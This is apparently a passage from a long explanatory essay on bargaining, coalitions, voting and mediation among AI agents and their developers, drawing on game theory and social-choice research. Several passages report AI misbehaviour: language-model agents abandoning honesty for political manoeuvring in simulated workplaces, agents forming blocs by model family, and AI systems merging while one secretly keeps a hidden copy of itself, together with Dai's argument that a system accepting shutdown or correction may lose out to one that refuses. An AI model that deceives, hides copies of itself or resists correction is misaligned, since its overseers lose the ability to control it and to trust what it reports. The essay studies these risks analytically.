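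It also shows which alternatives strengthen a bargainer. If the drug company can use the smaller computer while talks continue, the 20 it gains from doing so is part of the disagreement point. If it can get the 20 only by ending talks for good, it won't do so while it expects 50 from a deal, so the alternative doesn't affect the split. If ending talks were worth 60 to the company, a deal would give it exactly 60. War is often more like ending talks than like waiting. In the dispute over 100, fighting was worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Nash's rule gives A 60 if those values are the disagreement point, but only 50 if war is a way to leave the talks and delay hurts both sides equally.

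### Patient agents and fast agents

An AI agent's patience can differ from its principal's. If party 2 gave its agent a discount factor of 0.95, party 1's share as first proposer would fall from 69 to 51 per cent. Each principal therefore has reason to deploy an agent more patient than itself. This does no harm if the agents settle at once, as the model predicts, but if talks stall for a reason outside the model, the agents may tolerate longer delays than their principals can bear.

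If both parties are equally patient, the one that responds faster gets a larger share. Suppose one takes a minute to return a counter-offer and the other takes nine because a manager has to approve it. Refusing an offer then delays the slower side nine times as long, and the same kind of equations give the faster side about 90 per cent. This is hard to believe when a ten-minute delay makes almost no difference to either side. If each side instead pays a fixed fee per round, such as the price of running its model, a first proposer with the lower fee takes everything, even if the fees differ by a hundredth of a cent.

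The theory may predict very little about agents that reply within seconds. Binmore and colleagues note that if the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and lose less than 1 per cent of its value by waiting a round, any division can be an equilibrium. They think this exception seldom matters. But at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a one-second delay on a million-dollar deal costs about a third of a cent, so the exception could easily apply to fast software. The more dependable lesson is that real deadlines matter, so a company that will run out of cash next month is in a weak position however quickly its agent replies.

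### Three or more parties

Models of alternating offers predict the division much less precisely when a third party joins. If three parties take turns to propose and each values an agreement in the next round at least half as much as the same agreement now, every division can be an equilibrium. Theorists therefore often ignore the order of offers and ask what each coalition could obtain by itself.

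The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving and dealing only among its own members. The Shapley value gives each party the average amount it adds to the total when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Suppose a chip maker has one batch to sell, which is worth 3 to one AI company and 1 to another. In the core, the company that values it more buys it for between 1 and 3, and the other gets nothing. The Shapley value averages what each party adds to the total over the six orders in which the three could join. It gives the chip maker 1.67, the buyer 1.17 and the losing bidder 0.17, because in one order the losing bidder joins just after the chip maker and raises the total by 1. But a division that rewards every contribution may be unstable. Here, the chip maker and the buyer could leave the losing bidder out and keep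 its 0.17 for themselves.

Sometimes no division is stable. If any two of three parties can take a prize of 1 and share it, a division is stable only when each pair already has at least 1 between them. Adding up the three pairs counts each party twice, so the total would have to be at least 1.5. Only 1 is available, so the core is empty. The Shapley value gives each party a third, because whoever joins second adds the whole 1 and each party is second in two of the six orders. But any two parties can drop the third and take half each. The excluded party can then offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4, and the newly excluded party can make a better offer, so every coalition can lose a member to a higher bid. The three equal powers in the earlier example had the same problem. A binding contract would stop the bidding, but it would favour whichever pair signed first.

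### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Even two groups that both want a fair deal can fail to reach one if they favour different solutions. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this normative disagreement. In its simplest example, two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. A shared coin toss between the two concerts gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, the highest product of average payoffs.

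Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and then matched agents from different pairs. Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat, learning to maximise a given measure of the group's welfare and to punish partners who departed from it. Others had no explicit welfare measure but took account of how their own moves would affect what their partner learned. In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated. In two bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare measure did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those with different measures did much worse.

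One of the bargaining games took place on a grid. The players had to work together to collect some coins, which benefited one player more, but each could take other coins alone. Their total gain was highest when they always collected the joint coins. Under a second measure, which penalised inequality, the player who gained less could sometimes take a coin alone. On a scale where 0 meant failure and 1 was the best possible result by either measure, pairs of tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the total and 0.95 when both penalised inequality.

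Pairs of players with different measures scored 0.12 when the measures were assigned one way and 0.92 when they were swapped. This is probably because the favoured player in the low-scoring pairing maximised the total and punished the other for taking coins alone, while in the high-scoring pairing each player accepted at least as much as the other wanted. If so, we should expect self-interested principals to produce the low-scoring pairing, since each would choose the measure that suits it.

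Stastny and colleagues made some agents more flexible by giving them a list of acceptable measures. An agent that saw its partner following another measure on the list could switch to it, and punished only behaviour that fitted none of them. Replacing one agent in the bad pairing with a flexible one raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent they replaced. But a flexible agent ends up following whatever rule a stubborn partner insists on. Principals therefore face a game like Chicken when they decide how stubborn to make their agents.

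The experiments used small neural networks that knew each other's rewards, so they are weak evidence of how often today's agents would clash. The researchers also discarded some training runs in the concert game because agents meant to maximise the total had settled on the equal outcome. Discarding these runs may make the disagreement look more common than it was. Language models can discuss which rule to use before they play, and Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to do this.

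A procedure that Eric van Damme devised in 1986, and that Kıbrıs describes, can resolve some disagreements over which bargaining solution to use. Each party names a solution and claims what that solution would give it. If the claims conflict, any deal that gives a party more than it claimed is ruled out, and both solutions are applied again to the deals that remain. Suppose the drug company names Kalai-Smorodinsky and the weather service names Nash. The drug company's claim falls from 55.6 to 52.6, then to 51.3, and approaches the 50 that Nash's solution gives it. For a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's. But a claim based on the egalitarian solution would stay at 33.3 each, however many times the procedure was repeated. A party that prefers another solution also has little reason to accept a procedure that it knows will favour Nash's.

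### Should developers agree in advance?

Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that developers should coordinate before their systems have to bargain. More intelligence would not necessarily help the systems agree, because choosing a fair rule is itself a bargaining problem, and so is deciding how to choose one. Training may also have fixed their preferences by then. Torges cites experiments with people in which one person offers another a share of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across 15 small-scale societies, compared with 42 to 48 per cent among Western students. People from different cultures also seem to cooperate less with each other, but Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could explain it.

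Developers may find it easier to agree because they can't yet tell which bargaining rule will favour them. They can see that a clash would be harmful, so their problem is closer to pure coordination. This argument is strongest early on, before any developer expects to lead, because one that does will have a good idea of which rule suits it. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choice, but in a close race each may fix its rule before seeing what the others have done.

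Developers could build separate systems with compatible rules, for example by training them on the same measure of welfare and the same policy for punishing violations. Torges expects such agreements to be largely self-enforcing, because a developer that departs from the common rule causes a clash that also hurts its own system. This is plausible if the developers agree on a single rule, but less so if they agree only to be flexible, since Stastny and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could then gain by secretly making its own agent stubborn.

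The other option is to build one joint system, which would prevent bargaining between systems. The developers would also find it harder to back out, but they would have to manage the system together and decide, perhaps by voting, what it should do. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects to solve a coordination problem, and finds that they usually agree on standards instead. Countries built the CERN physics laboratory and the International Space Station together mainly to share costs or expertise.

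Developers could also run tournaments between their systems before release, which might reveal incompatible rules even if nobody had thought about the problem. Torges also considers requiring each new system to pass tests against existing ones, but this would let the first developer set the rule and so give everyone another reason to race. It's unclear how much of this coordination competition law would allow.

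### Whose numbers to use

Developers who agreed on a formula would still need payoffs to put into it. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two views of what these payoffs mean. On one view, they are only numbers that represent each party's preferences, so nobody can compare one party's 10 with another's. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions fit this view. On the other, payoffs measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay, and comparisons make sense. The egalitarian solution and maximising the total payoff both need such comparisons.

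Nash's rule doesn't compare one party's gains with another's, which is convenient when nobody can agree on a common scale, but it also ignores things that many people think matter. If the weather service needed its hours for storm warnings and the drug company wanted its own for marketing, the rule would still give them 50 hours each. It also favours parties that are more willing to take risks. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1, and the country prefers a higher one. If both sides' payoffs change in direct proportion to the tariff, Nash's rule sets it at 1/2. If the country is more averse to risk, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it at 1/3. Comparing gains by willingness to pay wouldn't be neutral either, because willingness to pay depends on wealth.

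Parties may also lie about their payoffs, and the best lie depends on the rule. Under the egalitarian solution, the weather service could get 80 hours instead of 66.7 by claiming that an hour was worth only 0.25 to it. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it could get 50 hours instead of 44.4 by pretending to have work for all 100. Neither lie works under Nash's rule, but claiming a payoff of 10 without a deal would raise its share from 50 hours to 60.

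Kıbrıs reports Crawford and Varian's finding that, under Nash's rule, each party does best to exaggerate its willingness to take risks as far as its known preferences allow, whatever the other does. When they are dividing a single good, these lies cancel out and each gets half. If the parties can also lie about which goods they prefer, no lie is best in every case, so each has to guess what the other will claim. Lies about what a party could get without a deal are riskier. If the drug company claimed it could get 60 without a deal and the weather service claimed 25, no division of the hours would satisfy both claims, and they would not rent the computer.

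## Collective choice when several groups share one AI system or rule

In bargaining, every party can refuse a deal and fall back on its disagreement point. Voting removes this protection, because the losers have to accept the result. In return, the members can act without everyone's consent, so no single member can hold up a decision to get better terms.

Suppose three groups can each earn 10 alone, or 45 in total by running one AI system together. If they bargain over the split before joining, no group will accept less than 10. If they join first and then divide the 45 by majority vote, two of them can take 22.5 each and leave the third with nothing. Joining is still worthwhile for a group that expects to be in the majority at least 44 per cent of the time (10 ÷ 22.5). That is likely if alliances shift from issue to issue, but not if the other two groups always vote together.

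Voting suits a technical standard, such as a message format for AI agents, because a group that loses the vote will usually adopt the winning format rather than use another one alone. Voting works less well for a limit on computing power, because the losers could gain by breaking it. Unless someone can enforce the limit, it will probably last only if every group prefers it to no agreement. It makes sense for groups that jointly own an AI system to bargain over the founding terms, including which questions need unanimity, and then vote on routine decisions.

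### Majorities that go in circles

Three groups are choosing a limit on the computing power that any of them may use to train an AI system.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Strict limit | Loose limit | No limit |
| Group 2 | Loose limit | No limit | Strict limit |
| Group 3 | No limit | Strict limit | Loose limit |

Group 3's ranking makes sense if it thinks a loose limit would cost money without making anyone safer. Groups 1 and 3 prefer the strict limit to the loose one, groups 1 and 2 prefer the loose limit to none, and groups 2 and 3 prefer no limit to the strict one. Whichever option they choose, two of the three groups would prefer another.

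Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide the outcome. If the groups first vote between the strict and loose limits, the strict limit wins but then loses to no limit. If they first vote between the loose limit and no limit, the loose limit wins but then loses to the strict one. If they first vote between the strict limit and no limit, no limit wins but then loses to the loose limit.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings fully escapes such problems. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out the conditions. Arrow's theorem applies to a finite number of voters and at least three options, and to any rule that meets four requirements:

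- The rule works for every combination of rankings that the voters might hold.
- It produces a complete and consistent collective ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

The only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group ranks A above B whenever one particular voter does, whatever the others want.

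Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual response is to give up the last requirement. Many rules then become available, but they can pick different winners from the same votes. In their example, 4 voters rank the options A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Here the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the method ignores the narrowest majority (A's one-vote win over B) and chooses B. Groups that agree to vote still have to agree on a rule, preferably before they know which one would favour them.

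Relaxing the first requirement can also help. If every group has an ideal limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction, majority votes among an odd number of groups can't cycle, and the middle group's ideal beats every alternative. Group 3 doesn't fit this pattern because it ranks the loose limit last, even though that limit lies between the other two options.

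### Strategic votes, and AI systems that cast them

Arrow took the voters' rankings as given, but voters can misreport them. Suppose the groups first vote between the strict and loose limits, then between the winner and no limit. If everyone votes honestly, the result is no limit, group 1's last choice. If group 1 instead votes for the loose limit in the first round, the loose limit wins both rounds and group 1 gets its second choice.

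Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking under any rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, unless the rule is a dictatorship or fewer than three options can win. The theorem doesn't cover choices between two options, where majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie, or rules that use chance, such as drawing one ballot at random and letting it decide.

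It also doesn't cover cases where the possible preferences are limited. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings that also applies to a shared limit. One party wants 3 and two others want 6. If the group takes the average, the result is 5 when everyone is honest, but the first party can lower it to 4 by asking for 0. If the group takes the median, the result is 6 whatever the first party asks for, so it has no reason to exaggerate. However, the median ignores how much the outcome matters to a losing party.

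Strategic voting takes effort and information, and this need has protected many committees in practice. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) measured this protection by training over 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks had only partial information about the other voters, such as who led in the polls. They learned to manipulate the Borda count easily but had little success against instant runoff, although a voter who knew every other ballot could have exploited it to their advantage. The two most resistant methods overall always elect a candidate who beats each of the others head to head, if one exists.

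In a vote among a few AI developers or states, the difficulty of calculating a strategic ballot will not protect the group from manipulation by AI voters. Four options can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an agent that can predict the other votes can try every possible ballot. An agent loyal to its principal would have strong reason to do so. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of exhaustive search to find the best ballot in 600 test elections of about this size, but reports no results for language models.

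Most other work on AI voters examines how well they decide together when they all vote sincerely. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment by Capponi and colleagues in which AI agents voted on 3,383 past proposals in eight DAOs, online organisations whose members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. The agents' decisions largely matched the real ones, which suggests that they can approximate a typical voter. Representing a member with unusual interests is harder. According to *AgentCity* (2026), an earlier study that favoured voting methods based on one-to-one comparisons tested them only with sincere agents. Sincerity may depend on the setting. In the simulated workplaces of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which included elections, introducing a salary led to political manoeuvring, and most models did not stay honest when the rules changed.

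AI voters may also form blocs that serve no principal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 9 to 25 agents, running on small models from several developers, vote repeatedly until enough of them agreed on a leader or on whom to exclude. The agents succeeded or failed together, so none gained by favouring its own kind. Yet in all 24 versions of the experiment where labels showed each agent's model family, the agents split along family lines. The success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. The blocs followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them, and no blocs formed in the 12 versions without labels. A company that runs all the agents can easily hide the labels, but rival states will want to know which agents belong to whom.

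### Votes are not the same as power

The founders of a shared AI system might give each member votes in proportion to the money or computing power it contributes. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The first member can win with either of the others, but the second and third can't win without the first because they have only 50 votes together. The second and third members therefore have equal power, although the second has 49 times as many votes.

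The Shapley value, used earlier to divide the gains among a chip maker and two AI companies, can measure this. The three members can join a coalition one at a time in six possible orders. The first member turns the coalition from losing to winning in four of those orders, and each of the others does so in one, so their shares of power are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If a decision needed 52 votes instead, the first and second members would each have half the power and the third would have none, since its vote could never change a result.

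International bodies have produced such cases. In the council of the European Economic Community from 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. Decisions that went to a weighted vote needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. In the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block them by itself, which no other country can do.

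The measure treats every order as equally likely, but in real politics some orders are more likely than others. If the first member would never side with the third, the third has no power, even if the measure assigns it some. The measure also leaves out influence that doesn't come from votes. If a member supplies chips that nobody else can make, its threat to leave may matter more than its vote.

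### Adding up payoffs

Rankings show that a group prefers one policy to another but not by how much. Choices between gambles give more information. If a group would accept a coin toss between its best and worst outcomes in place of a middling outcome, it values the middling outcome at no more than halfway between the two. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used this kind of information to reach a more positive result than Arrow's.

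Harsanyi proved that a group's payoff must be a weighted sum of its members' payoffs if the group and all its members rank gambles by expected payoff, using the same probabilities, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, the weights can all be positive.

If the principals sharing an AI system agree on the probabilities, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of their expected payoffs. The system can choose between policies by lottery, so the expected payoffs it can deliver to two principals form a shape with no dents. A straight line can touch this shape at any efficient point without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives the weights.

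Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, which depend on the units of each party's payoffs. Choosing the weights is another bargaining problem, which a rule such as Nash's can settle. Even once chosen, the weights may not single out one deal. In the supercomputer example, when the weather service's payoff counts double, Nash's deal and every other efficient deal give the same maximum weighted total, because they all lie on one straight line.

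### When the groups expect different things

Harsanyi's result depends on shared probabilities, which rival groups may not have. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

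If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and Alice is 90% sure the cake is red while Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy in advance, but a robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can't follow it. With roughly equal weights it would always halve the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30, and with very unequal weights it would always give the whole cake to the same person.

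Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the general rule. An efficient shared policy must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and its weights must change as the system observes the world:

*new weight is proportional to old weight × the probability that the party gave to what the system observed*

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. If the event occurs, multiplying each group's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If the event doesn't occur, they become 0.2 and 0.8. A group that twice gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.8, while the other gives it 0.2, ends up with 94 per cent of the weight.

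This follows because an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the groups' expected payoffs, each calculated in advance with that group's own probabilities. In that sum, each group's payoff from an event is multiplied by its weight and by the probability it gave that event. The system therefore in effect settles a bet, favouring groups that gave a higher probability to what happened. When the groups share the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

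Each group should want such a policy at the outset, because each expects to win. But they can't all be right about the odds, and a government may hesitate to risk its influence over a powerful AI system on a disagreement about forecasts. The loser of the cake bet gets nothing when it could have had half. If it can still leave, it has reason to do so, just as the loser of Powell's lottery had reason to fight. The groups could set a minimum weight for each group, though each would expect to give up some gains by doing so.

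Critch's result also assumes that each group knows what the other believes and has already learned what it can from the disagreement. If Alice suspects that Bob has inside information about the cake, she should revise her forecast or pay him for the information rather than bet against him. Critch adds that parties may misstate their beliefs or exaggerate what they could get without a deal. A group that can influence the event would also have reason to make its own forecast come true. Efficiency alone rules out very little, since a policy that serves only one group is efficient too.

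These problems seem manageable if the groups bet on small, verifiable matters that neither controls. For large questions, such as whether an AI system will prove dangerous, the result is more useful as a warning. Groups with different forecasts will see gains in departing from fixed weights, even though such weights look neutral, and may press for terms that favor them if their own forecast comes true.

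### Could rival AI systems merge?

The parties that combine their goals might be AI systems themselves. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because of private information. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and staff serve the owners. Dai suggested that two AI systems could avoid that problem too, by building a third system to maximise a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would need to check the new system only once, as they built it, which seems easier than proving what code an existing system is running. Dai thought any society of AI systems might merge into one in this way.

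In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai drew two conclusions. First, AI systems that merged would not need property laws to keep peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that people could rely on AI systems to respect human property because the systems would need the same laws. Second, a system that lets people switch it off or correct it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, and so lose out to rivals that can cooperate more closely.

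The proposal deals with enforcement better than with bargaining, because the two systems would still have to agree on the weights, and either could threaten to stay out. Critch's result points to another problem, which is that Dai's merged system would average the two systems' beliefs as well as their goals. In the cake example, with equal weights, it would assign red and green equal probability, halve the cake and give each party 20, when each could have expected 27.

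Today's systems are also neural networks with no written goal that an engineer could extract and average. This objection may be temporary, because AI systems might one day be able to isolate their goals or build successors with clearer ones. Cheating may be a more lasting problem, because a system can hand over its known assets and keep a hidden copy of itself elsewhere. Transferring assets gradually at a site that both sides monitor would reduce this risk more for physical assets than for software.

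When AI systems belong to rival groups, a loyal agent would need its principal's permission to merge with another. A company whose agent merged with a competitor's would lose the agent it could fall back on if the arrangement failed. The principals then face the choice Torges described between compatible systems and a joint one.

### Social choice in AI training

Developers already combine conflicting preferences when they train a single model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Conitzer and colleagues argue that this is collective choice by an opaque rule, and that developers should choose the rule deliberately. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several responses, an explicit voting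 rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model predicts how each kind of person would rate the responses, and the system uses these predictions to simulate a vote.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research showing that RLHF, given unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, ranks responses by a version of the Borda count. Each response's score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. RLHF therefore tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them.

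Real reward models are less flexible, because the same parameters determine the scores of all responses. As a result, a trained model can fail even the most basic requirement, which is to rank one response above another when everyone prefers it. Researchers have constructed cases in which this happens.

An alternative that doesn't use scores is the maximal lottery, a random mixture of options that does at least as well as any other mixture in an average majority comparison. In the dispute over computing limits, it would give each of the three policies a one-third chance. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. Halpern and colleagues report that when people's choices follow the standard statistical model and are fairly consistent, the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare achieved is at least twice as large for standard RLHF as for the lottery.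 A lottery over a chatbot's answers is easy to accept because the next user gets another draw, but states are less likely to accept a single draw that decides whether any of them may train a more powerful system.

Other developers could train several reward models for different parts of the population, or use AI to write statements that most people can support. These methods mostly treat the people who give feedback as a sample of individuals who each have little influence and no strategy, an assumption that organised groups could exploit.

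Groups that share an AI system could lie about their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that even methods designed for people with diverse preferences can be manipulated. Under one of them, a single participant can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating its view on a feature that nobody cares about. A group could also take part many times under false names, a danger Conitzer and colleagues note for any vote held over the internet.

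A subtler way for a group to change the result is to add options. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer response Y to X, 60 per cent prefer Y to Z, and 70 per cent prefer X to Z. If each response's score is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative, Y scores 60 per cent and X scores 55, so Y wins. If a group that favours X then submits two rewordings of Z, X's score rises to 62.5 per cent and Y's stays at 60. X now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide which responses count as similar.

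When the parties are states or companies, how to count votes is contentious. Counting every person equally would let a large country outvote a small one, while counting every country equally would let several small countries outvote a large one, and any compromise brings back the problems of weighted voting. A rule that raises average welfare may also leave one group worse off than it would be on its own. An individual who rates chatbot answers can do little about that, but a large company or a state can leave and build its own system. Conitzer and colleagues think such a split can be sensible, as when diners who disagree go to different restaurants. But the separate AI systems, unlike the diners, may later have to deal with each other while pursuing the goals that led their owners to split.

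## Private information and what a mediator can do

In the dispute over 100, A risked a fight because it didn't know B's cost of fighting. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly ordinary conditions, even better negotiators or better rules for negotiating can't prevent all such losses.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other. Ideally, it would change hands whenever the buyer values it more. No bargaining procedure has an equilibrium with this result if four conditions hold:

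- The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within a known range, and the ranges overlap, so that trade is not certain to be worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their expected gain and neither like nor dislike risk.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

Suppose the seller's cost of giving up the object and the buyer's value for it are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 25 plus two-thirds of its cost, and the buyer offers 8.3 plus two-thirds of its value. A seller with a cost of 40 therefore asks for 51.7, and a buyer with a value of 60 offers 48.3. They don't trade, although a price of 50 would have given each a gain of 10.

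With these strategies, trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. Half of all pairs could gain by trading, but only 28 per cent of all pairs do. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so trade still achieves 27/32, or 84 per cent, of the possible gain, an average of 14.1 out of 16.7 across all pairs. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure achieves a higher average gain in this case.

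Their proof covers every bargaining procedure, however long. For any procedure, a clerk could ask each side privately for its value, work out how the two would have bargained, and announce the result. Neither side can gain by lying to the clerk, because it could have made the same gain by bargaining differently, and it was already bargaining as well as it could. Such a clerk can match any procedure, so it is enough to show that no clerk can arrange every worthwhile trade without giving one side a reason to lie.

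The difficulty is paying for honesty. Neither side has a reason to lie if the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value. But with a cost of 40 and a value of 60, the clerk would collect 40 and pay out 60. In the example, an outsider would have to supply at least 16.7 on average, as much as the total gains from trade.

More skilful AI agents can't remove this loss, because the theorem already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. Changing one of the theorem's conditions can remove it. If everyone knows that the seller's cost is below 40 and the buyer's value is above 60, both sides always gain from trading at a fixed price of 50. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) shows that shared ownership often solves the problem too, because a partner who might end up either buying or selling has less reason to exaggerate in one direction. Parties could also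 find a way to prove their values instead of just stating them.

### How a mediator without force can help

A mediator has no power to impose terms, and a party that would mislead its rival has reason to mislead the mediator too. The mediator can still help by withholding some of what it hears. For example, it can ask each side privately whether it would accept a certain split, and announce the answers only if both say yes. A side that refuses never learns that the other was willing, so agreeing to a modest share doesn't reveal weakness.

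Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, worked out how much a mediator can achieve this way. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, which a war would shrink to 70. Each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. In a war, a strong side takes the whole 70 from a weak one, while two equally strong or equally weak sides get 35 each. A strong side therefore expects 52.5 from war, so it won't accept an even split of 50 without learning more about its opponent. Each side privately reports its strength to the mediator, who follows a published rule.

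| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 for the strong side with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, otherwise quits, and the sides fight |

A weak side expects 43.75 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong, because the risk of a war it would lose cancels the gain from lying. A strong side that receives a 50–50 proposal can't tell whether its opponent is weak. The chance that it is weak is 3/7, so fighting is worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, the same as accepting. If both sides are honest and accept, they avoid war 87.5 per cent of the time. If they told each other their strength directly, the best honest arrangement would avoid it 80 per cent of the time.

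An arbitrator with the power to enforce a ruling could do no better than the mediator. The arbitrator would give a strong side 62.5 against a weak one. A mediator can't propose 62.5, because a strong side that knew its opponent was weak would fight for 70. But the mediator can sometimes propose 70 and sometimes 50, which gives the strong side 62.5 on average, and the strong side accepts both proposals. Hörner and colleagues proved that the best mediator always matches the best arbitrator in their model.

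The mediator must keep the reports secret and be willing to quit. Quitting is hard for anyone who wants peace, because two strong sides would accept a 50–50 split at that point. But if the mediator never quit, every weak side would claim to be strong. Mediation also helps only if the private information is about who would win. As Hörner and colleagues note, Fey and Ramsay found that mediation adds nothing to direct talks when each side's private information is its own cost of fighting, which is what B was hiding from A.

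Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this rule on 72 people, with a computer as the mediator. Weak players admitted their weakness to the mediator 57 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent when they wrote directly to their opponents, but peace was no more frequent. One reason is that the rule leaves a strong player indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who is offered 50 is more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and fighting becomes the better choice. Mediation also brought no more peace when another 72 people played a version with fewer strong players and a different rule to match.

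### Why a biased mediator may be easier to believe

Some mediators have their own information, perhaps from spies, about whether a side would fight. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that the other side is more likely to believe a mediator who favours it. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade as Russia was warning Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO invasion seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Haig's sympathy for Britain and Russia's support for Serbia. But NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months, so the comparison is only suggestive.

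More surprisingly, the theory implies that a neutral mediator may not be credible either. In the example of A and B, suppose a mediator can tell with 80 per cent reliability whether B's cost of fighting is 10 or 40. If it tells A that B's cost is high, A will demand 100, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a fight. If it says the cost is low, A will demand only 70, and there will be no fight. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore always say the cost is low. A will ignore it and demand 100, and A and B will fight half the time.

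A mediator that shares A's interests has reason to be honest. When B's cost is probably high, demanding 100 gets A an average of 90 instead of 70, so the mediator will say so unless a fight would cost the mediator itself more than 100. A can then believe the mediator when it advises restraint, and the chance of a fight falls from 50 to 10 per cent. If the bias is too strong, the mediator will urge A to demand 100 whatever it has learned.

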